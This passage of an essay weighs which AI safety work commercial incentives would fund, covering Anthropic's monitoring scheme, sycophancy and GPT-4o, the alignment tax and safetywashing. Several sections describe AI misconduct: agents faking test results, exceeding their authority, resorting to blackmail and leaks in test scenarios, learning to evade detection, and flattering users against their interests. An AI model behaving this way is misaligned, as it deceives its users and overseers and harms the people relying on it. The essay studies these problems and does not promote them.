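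Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud provider's in some versions, scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor answers, and the customer's security team investigates. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. Anthropic does not charge for the scheme, but customers who store their own data pay their cloud provider to store and move it.

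The scheme protects customers as well as outsiders. It looks for stolen credentials, which a thief could use to run up bills or reach confidential files. It also looks for agents that exceed their instructions by breaking into a company's internal databases, and for attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo: "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them." A bank might well pay for the first two kinds of monitoring even if it were not concerned about biological weapons.

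Sending the warning to the customer works well if the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch them. It works badly if the customer is the culprit, because the culprit then receives the warning. Under the June rule, Anthropic's own reviewers could have examined a flagged conversation. OpenAI's design leaves the developer with at least a warning signal. Anthropic does limit the scheme to eligible organisations and still screens individual requests, so a malicious firm would face some checks. Still, in giving customers more of what they wanted, the compromise protected outsiders somewhat less in this respect.

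Outsiders also had less protection during the changeover. Until the new scheme was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers plain zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. By the reasoning the company gave in June, it could not detect patterns across those customers' requests without storing their data.

### What the retention rule cost

The rule was in force for most of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's investor prospectus, put revenue for the quarter at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the previous quarter, and considered this disappointing by Anthropic's standards. The prospectus discusses the trouble over data retention, and Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for the slowdown, along with users' dislike of several of Anthropic's other models, an impressive new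 model from OpenAI, and possibly lower AI use in the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company also returned to an operating loss.

The slowdown had too many causes to show how much the rule cost in sales. The loss could easily have been large, because even 1 per cent of the quarter's revenue would be about $170 million. Microsoft's reaction and the speed of Anthropic's retreat both suggest that the company had a lot to lose.

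Anthropic imposed the June rule on its most security-conscious customers, who had specifically paid for the opposite, and no competitor had forced it to. This is some evidence that the rule went beyond the baseline. The company may have expected customers to accept the rule more readily than they did, which would make it partly a commercial misjudgement. Still, a developer that thought only about sales would be unlikely to have tried it.

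The September scheme is harder to classify. The storage arrangements and encryption keys are ordinary product work, done to win back regulated customers. But Anthropic could have satisfied those customers more cheaply by permanently returning to plain zero retention and giving up pattern detection. Instead, it built a more complicated system to keep the monitoring. Whether that extra effort counts as additional safety work depends on how much banks wanted the monitoring and what Anthropic feared would happen without it.

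### Whether fear of punishment would pay for the rest

The baseline includes work a developer does to avoid regulation, lawsuits or scandal, so it also includes safeguards for third parties if those threats are strong enough to make the developer fund them.

The argument becomes more persuasive as safeguards become cheaper. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on running its models and a misuse scandal would cost it $2 billion. The 2025 classifiers would add 23.7 per cent to its running costs, or $237 million a year, so they would pay for themselves only if they cut the yearly chance of a scandal by about 12 percentage points. The 2026 classifiers would add 0.8 per cent, or about $8 million, and would need to cut it by only 0.4 points. The calculation leaves out the cost of annoying customers with refusals. Even so, a company that would have rejected the older system on financial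 grounds might adopt the newer one.

Once Anthropic had decided to use classifiers, it had a financial reason to make them cheaper, so its 2026 research on them was partly ordinary cost-cutting. But Anthropic also published the method, which other developers can copy. The original decision may have been safety work that would not otherwise have been funded and that led, a year later, to a safeguard cheap enough for a purely commercial rival to use.

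The threat of regulation became concrete soon after Fable 5 went on sale. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. According to media reports, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities and taken their findings to the White House. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. A bank that had built its help line on Fable would also have learned that it could lose its supplier overnight if the model's safeguards failed to protect strangers.

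Such an order gives every developer a financial reason to prevent jailbreaks. But Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that competing models would reveal the same information without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, added that taking the models away also hurt the companies that used them to find flaws in their own software. If these critics were right, the order gave developers a reason to prevent the jailbreaks that alarm officials, which may not be the ones most likely to kill people.

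Anthropic built its first classifiers well before this, in line with a voluntary policy on increasingly capable models. That makes it more likely that the early work was additional, though a company may also adopt a voluntary policy to forestall regulation or reassure buyers. Anthropic is also a poor stand-in for a developer that cares only about profit, because it is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues write that OpenAI also uses a two-stage system, which begins by checking whether a conversation is about biology. The two rivals may have adopted similar safeguards because they share a conviction or because they fear the same regulators.

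Lawsuits are a weaker threat for the worst kinds of misuse. The victims of a biological attack might never learn that a model had helped, and a company that expects to escape blame nine times out of ten will discount the damages accordingly. A company also can't pay more than it is worth. The figures Jones uses imply a value of about $10 million per life, so an attack that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. Roytburg put Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion. Even if a court traced the attack to Anthropic's model and awarded the company's entire value, its shareholders would bear less than a tenth of the loss.

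## Sycophancy: when users reward the unsafe behaviour

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. Suppose a customer tells the bank's chatbot that she plans to put her savings into her brother's restaurant, and the model calls this a brave and generous idea. It has invented no facts and nobody has tampered with it, but she needed to hear that she could lose the money, and she still gives the answer a thumbs-up. Customers dislike invented fees and fraudulent payments when they notice them, but many enjoy flattery, so a developer that trains a model not to flatter may lose some of their approval.

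### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describing how the updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

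OpenAI updates its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

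A modest change in the weights can make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.8 points higher on thumbs feedback. If thumbs feedback has a share w of the total weight and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when 0.8w is greater than 0.2(1−w), which happens once w passes 20 per cent. Raising w from 10 to 30 per cent would therefore switch training from favouring the frank answer to favouring the flattering one.

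The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat. OpenAI's safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But trials of that kind rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped to cause the sycophancy, so the trial was poorly suited to catching it.

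Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly raised sycophancy. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable figures and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, block a launch even when user trials look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

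### How people rate a flattering model

Several groups have since tested whether people prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or criticised them.

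People whose side the model took rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again.

The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025) told the critical model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper. Many people would dislike such a model even if they didn't like flattery.

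In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging models, then choose one to continue with. The flattering model was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third or so expected if style made no difference. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

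These preferences have limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss public policy with one version. They also tested each version's accuracy by repeatedly challenging its answers to factual questions, and its consistency by describing the same quarrel to it from each side. The last two columns below show how users' ratings of each version differed from those of the frank version, on a five-point scale.

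| Version of the model | Right after being challenged | Cleared both sides of a quarrel | Satisfaction | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 81.9% | 19% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 25% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 41% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 63% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

The frank version did worst with users, but the flattering versions did no better than the default. This suggests that approval rises with flattery up to roughly the level of today's models and then stops rising. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so a warmer but equally accurate version might have done better.

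Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the strongest evidence, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, that demand for flattery has limits. They gave 1,500 people decisions to make, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. When they made a chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and somewhat fewer wanted to use it again. The ordinary chatbot already favoured arguments for whatever the user was leaning towards, yet on average it drew people with opposite leanings closer together, probably because it also gave them useful information.

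Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from their different topics. Someone deciding how to invest wants information, but someone who has just quarrelled with a sister may want sympathy and reward a model for taking their side.

### A baseline below the safe level

Buyers stop demanding fewer hallucinations while models still make errors, and many do not care whether a model resists jailbreaks, so a profit-seeking developer does too little about either problem. It may actively make sycophancy worse by paying engineers to collect approval data and train the model towards flattery.

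The market fails here partly because users don't notice the harm. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Those who saw random examples that fitted the rule found it 29.5 per cent of the time, nearly five times as often as those who talked to an ordinary chatbot, which tended to confirm their guesses. Someone who leaves such a conversation confident and wrong sees no reason to complain. When people overlook harm to themselves in making a choice, economists call that harm an internality. Sycophancy also causes externalities, which are harms to other people, such as a sister who never gets an apology.

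As a rough illustration, suppose frankness is scored from 0 to 100, users prefer a model at 40, the safe level is 80, and a model at level c loses the developer 0.1(c−40)² million dollars a year in subscriptions. Moving from 40 to 80 would then cost $160 million a year. Almost none of this would appear in a safety budget, because the engineering might be cheap, as it was when OpenAI went back to a version it already had. Measuring additional safety work by a lab's spending would therefore miss nearly all of the lost revenue.

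If a purely commercial rival would train its model to flatter users, the counterfactual criterion also gives a lab credit just for declining to do so. This is odd, because a lab should meet that standard as a minimum.

OpenAI faced this demand in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. Many users objected, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (theinnovationattorney) dates the retirement of several GPT-4o variants to February 2026. The users who objected did not necessarily want to be misled. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed online discussions of ChatGPT, quotes a comment that an AI's validation had improved one woman's mental health. Others in the discussions feared that such validation would encourage people to cut themselves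 off from friends who were trying to help. A developer would have to keep the warmth that some users valued while dropping the endorsement that worried others.

### Outcry and lawsuits as a motive

Public anger and legal action give developers a commercial reason to resist this demand. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand stronger safeguards on chatbots, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026).

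Less than two weeks later, New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported that investigators asked how ChatGPT keeps users engaged and treats minors, and explicitly asked about sycophancy.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. The states want damages, civil penalties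 and court orders to change the product. Dozens of private suits preceded theirs, and British Columbia had sued in September (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

These allegations go well beyond what OpenAI has admitted. The company accepts that its April 2025 update was sycophantic, that such behaviour can raise mental-health concerns, and that it released the update despite some testers' doubts. It calls this a mistake, while the states allege that the design was deliberate. The experiments cannot settle the matter, because they show that flattery can change what adults think about a quarrel or a number puzzle, not that a chatbot caused a teenager's death.

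OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people that many rival products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the incidents in the suits may predate it. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said some of the new protections did not work as intended.

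A developer has good reason to take such suits seriously even before a court rules. Also in August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' addiction to social media, which resolved claims by nearly every state. Lawyers may also find a chatbot's part in a suicide easier to trace than its part in a biological attack, because the family may have a record of the conversation. In the example above, suppose each extra point of frankness saves the developer $4 million a year in expected legal costs. The developer would then raise the level until the next point lost it $4 million in subscriptions. That happens where 0.2(c−40) = 4, so the threat of lawsuits moves the baseline to c = 60, halfway to the safe level.

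Actual lawsuits concern suicides, violence and harm to children, so a profit-seeking developer would concentrate on conversations about self-harm and on minors' accounts. People don't sue because a chatbot talked them out of apologising. The default model that Naveed and Fain tested, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, still sided with users' stated views on 72 to 80 per cent of test questions, where a neutral model would do so about half the time. The legal threat could therefore lead developers to make their products safer for teenagers but leave everyday flattery of adults largely unchanged.

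### Whether long-term trust favours honest models

Developers can reply that flattery is bad business in the long run, because users eventually stop trusting a model that agrees with everything. OpenAI appealed to this idea when it promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. If the idea is right, a patient company interested only in profit would correct sycophancy without pressure from the courts, and the April update was a commercial mistake as well as a safety failure.

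The episode gives this some support. OpenAI's trial users liked the update, but the company withdrew it within days of the full release because of early usage and feedback. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also support it, since their participants liked the extra flattery less after only a few conversations. They also compared 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time, although the Stanford researchers who tracked models' known weaknesses reported that sycophancy had grown.

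Ibrahim and colleagues tested the claim over a longer period and found that a flattering model kept its appeal. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or to no model at all. Those with a model discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Users of the flattering model felt increasingly understood, which suggests that their trust did not wear off. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral model, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

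People dropped out at similar rates whichever model they had, but the researchers paid them to stay, so this is weak evidence about whether customers would cancel a subscription. The study also lasted only three weeks. Users might take a year to become disillusioned, or might do so only after acting on bad advice and realising where it came from. The developers are best placed to find out, because they can see which users return month after month.

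For now, the reply holds for the crudest flattery. A company that planned ahead would probably have avoided the April update, and Naveed and Fain found no benefit in going beyond the default. But their experiment also suggests that making the default franker would lower approval, at least if the model also became less warm, and nobody has shown that approval would recover if the company waited.

OpenAI also proposed giving users more control, including a choice of personalities. This could help people who want frank advice and know how to ask for it. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, most people who had tried all three styles chose the flattering one, so users may mainly use this control to bring back the flattery the developer removed.

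## The claim that aligned models are better products

OpenAI's best commercial argument for alignment came from a method similar to the training on users' approval that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic three years later. The argument is that people get more use out of a model that does what they mean, so a developer that aligns its models should earn back the cost in sales. If this is true of alignment in general, all of it belongs in the baseline of work that would have been funded anyway, and developers get no credit for it under the counterfactual criterion.

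### InstructGPT

OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the model it was selling at the time, to predict the next word on web pages, so GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote several more requests for stories.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each prompt in another set, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to write answers that the second model would score highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

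When both models had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

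The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models, at least for OpenAI's customers' language tasks. A company interested only in profit would also have invested in this alignment work.

But these customers were mostly getting obedience. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, and the finished model usually followed instructions even when the result could harm someone. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. In the bank example, the method would help a model answer the question about fees, but it would also help the would-be poisoner. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which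 those people may not want.

### The alignment tax

InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. This drop in performance was an alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano popularised the term.

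OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the last step. Roughly, the model then learned to maximise

reward − β × (drift from the imitation stage) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

The prompts in this step all came from OpenAI's customers, and with γ at zero, the model could lose skills that those prompts seldom required. A well-chosen γ restored most of those skills and hardly affected how much the contractors liked the answers. The model then beat GPT-3 on one of the tests, though it still trailed on reading comprehension and translation. Raising β to keep the model closer to its earlier version worked less well.

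Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, later described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax makes the model worse at something, a development tax is the researchers' time, contractors' pay and computing power that alignment requires, and a time-to-deployment tax delays the release. Leike guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3, far more than a comparison of computing power alone would suggest. The work had taken about nine months, but OpenAI could repeat it in three once the tools existed.

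Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model must write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it must write four answers for only a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 per cent (Leike's figure is 40, which counts the first answer as extra).

Leike thought even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another developer's model. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses, and two rivals with fewer safeguards became more popular, though they differed in other ways too. But Leike thought alignment made language models much easier to use, a strongly negative tax, since most customers preferred InstructGPT to an unaligned model of similar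 size. That preference did not reflect content restrictions, which could carry a tax of their own.

The tax has not disappeared. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training, and proposes a way to reduce it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on general tests when their early training had included extra material meant to make them better aligned. A developer might accept that loss for a model its customers trust, but would probably hesitate if the benefit went to people other than its customers.

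### The case for a negative tax

An older view in AI safety was that researchers should avoid work that might also make AI more capable, because it could bring dangerous systems closer. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 post, reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 per cent disagreed that alignment research should be avoided if it has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, although they expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work. One commenter objected that "some probability" could be tiny, so even a very cautious researcher might have disagreed.

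The post recommends looking for techniques that make a model both safer and so much more capable that even "greedy capitalists" would have to adopt them. Its main example is GPT-4, which became more useful and better aligned after training on human feedback.

Sam Altman had made a similar argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately and wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. *How we think about safety and alignment* later added that OpenAI learns about safety by releasing systems in steps and studying how they behave. But Altman also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. He would not need to call for this if safety came only as a by-product of capability, so even on his account some safety work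 has to go beyond what better products bring.

Several commenters on the 2024 post thought it arrived at a negative alignment tax by counting usefulness as alignment. A model that ignores every instruction is neither useful nor aligned, so training it to follow them improves both by definition. The fairer comparison is with a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse anything, which might well be more useful to customers.

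Another commenter gave the example of "System 2 alignment", which means having an agent think through the consequences of an action before it acts. The term comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. An agent that checks whether its plan will work is a better product. Also checking whether the plan is ethical takes slightly longer, so the ethics check has a small positive alignment tax. Customers would pay for an agent that checks whether its plan will work, but the ethics check might exist only because the developer wanted it.

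Even where the alignment tax is negative, inventing a technique and adopting it can deserve different credit. Any commercial developer would have used training on human feedback once it had proved profitable. But the method was developed on simulated robots and Atari games, years before anyone could sell a chatbot trained with it. A donor who funds the invention of such a technique may achieve a lot, because companies will then pay to spread it.

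### Which safety scores rise with capability

The developers' argument suggests that safety should improve as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on models of the time. The term means presenting gains in general capability, or ordinary product work, as progress in safety. A developer can do this easily if a safety benchmark mostly measures capability.

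The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. They rescaled results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics so that each test had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. With only two tests, whose scores tend to rise together, each would get a weight of 1/√2. A model 1 unit above average on knowledge and 0.6 above on mathematics would then score (1 + 0.6)/√2, or about 1.13. For 26 chat models, the combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation across the 12 tests.

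Next they compared the models' order on the capability score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models without ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five models, in which rank 1 is the most capable, the most truthful or the least sycophantic.

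| Model | Capability | Truthfulness | Freedom from sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For truthfulness, the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For freedom from sycophancy, they add up to 36, so the correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. A developer that trained only for capability could advertise the truthfulness result but would have to worry about the sycophancy result.

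Ren and colleagues found both patterns in real models. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and the researchers treated any correlation below 0.4 as low. On every benchmark in the table, a higher score means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
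|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

With 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation above about 0.39 or below about -0.39 one time in twenty. The correlations for stereotypes and jailbreaks are therefore compatible with no relationship.

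The result can also depend on the choice of measure. Suppose one model assigns each of its answers a 95 per cent chance of being right and is right 95 per cent of the time, while another assigns 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In the study, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score as progress in calibration when its model had only learned more facts.

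### Later tests of the pattern

The 2024 figures describe models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far behind those of late 2026, but later studies have found similar patterns. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the honesty test that Anthropic later used on Claude Mythos Preview. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

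Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on ethics and bias tests often correlated more closely with scores on capability tests than with each other. One question in BBQ, a popular test of bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may say John, but so may a model that reasons badly. The accuracy score on BBQ behaved more like a reasoning score than a bias score. Because this accuracy score is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models, they can appear to reduce bias by making a model smarter. The study's main patterns held for models released before and after October 2024.

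Results for agents are less settled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with how they behaved as agents. More knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. They were also more likely to resort to blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, but the correlation between knowledge and avoiding this behavior weakened from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40. Small samples can be misleading here, as an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when the researchers looked at 18.

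### From correlation to credit

One could infer from these results that work on a safety property that rises with capability deserves no credit as safety work. On this reasoning, customers pay for capability, so developers will keep increasing it, and the property will improve anyway. Ren and colleagues come close to this view when they advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve, and developers to claim a safety gain only if safety has improved more than capability would explain.

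The inference goes wrong if developers have been adding more safety training to each new model. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so safety and capability would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. If developers stopped the safety training because the correlation seemed to make it unnecessary, the correlation would disappear. Similarly, the strong negative correlation in the table could turn positive if developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models.

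Ren and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also tested base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into chatbots. In these models, capability still had a correlation of 0.70 with TruthfulQA and 0.64 with MT-Bench, so most of the pattern for these two benchmarks probably comes from capability. The researchers recommend rechecking the correlations whenever training methods change.

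A property can also correlate with capability and still be expensive to achieve. Imagine three generations of a model that block 60, 80 and 95 per cent of prompt injections. Each is more capable than the last, so the rank correlation between capability and the share blocked is 1. But the developer may have spent $5 million on defences for the first generation, $20 million for the second and $80 million for the third. Whether the $80 million counts as additional safety work depends on whether customers would have paid for it, which a ranking of models can't show.

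A low correlation with capability doesn't rule out commercial funding either. Sycophancy got worse with capability, but a developer facing dozens of lawsuits has a financial reason to reduce it. The study of safetywashing is therefore a good guide to one part of the baseline, what larger models bring without further effort, but a much poorer guide to another part, what a profit-seeking developer would do.

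Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that developers' decisions matter. Buyers choosing among models with similar knowledge scores could evidently get quite different levels of safety, depending on the developer. The developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of it for resisting jailbreaks. Some developers may have done more because their customers asked for it and others out of conviction, but the scores can't distinguish between these motives.

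Real improvements in every property that rises with capability may not make AI safer overall, because a more capable model can do more damage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could not have helped design a weapon.

### Agents that behave and agents that seem to

The commercial argument for alignment has become stronger since companies began to use agents. Suppose a bank asks a coding agent to repair its payments software. The agent can't find the fault, so it writes a program that recognises the bank's tests and returns the expected answers. The bank discovers this when a real payment fails, and it will then be willing to pay for an agent that doesn't cheat on tests. A more capable agent that cheats may be worth less to the bank than a weaker one that reports that it can't fix a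 fault.

The bank also wants its agents to stay within their instructions. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) requires an agent to accomplish the task, stay within the authority it was given and reject control by attackers. An agent that corrects a customer's address and then closes her unused savings account without being asked exceeds its authority but meets the other two requirements. Tests that record only whether a model complied or refused would miss this failure, but the customer will complain and the bank will raise it with the developer.

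Customers complain only about misbehavior they notice, so a developer that relies on complaints may reward an agent that only appears to behave. Suppose an agent cheats on 10 tasks in every 100, and customers notice and complain about half of these. One remedy stops all the cheating, while a cheaper one stops only the kinds that customers notice. Both reduce complaints from 5 per 100 tasks to none, but with the cheaper one the agent still cheats on 5 tasks. A developer that judged its work by complaints would choose the cheaper remedy and might not realize that the two differ.

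Training could produce this result without anyone intending it. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a scenario in which developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, and each round leaves a model better at avoiding detection. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued more broadly that training on human feedback makes alignment worse because it hides a model's failures. The post's defenders replied that without such training, leading models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. Both sides could be right, because the training can remove visible dangers and make the remaining ones harder to find.

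The market has some protection against this. Hidden cheating in software often comes to light months later, when something breaks, and a bank that has been harmed by it once may pay for independent checks. Anthropic's newer models, for instance, write far fewer dishonest summaries of their own coding work, and programmers can eventually discover that kind of dishonesty themselves. A customer has much less reason to pay to find out whether an agent that does excellent work would behave differently if it could escape its developer's control.

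## Anthropic's prospectus: safety as a selling point and as a cost

Anthropic wants customers like the bank, which will pay more for an agent it can trust. The company has long presented itself as the most responsible AI developer, and its leaders argue that this helps it sell. In autumn 2026 it also had to persuade investors, as it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. On 26 October it filed the prospectus required in the United States, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Companies must disclose in a prospectus whatever might hurt the business, so this one gives some idea of where Anthropic's safety commitments could cost it money.

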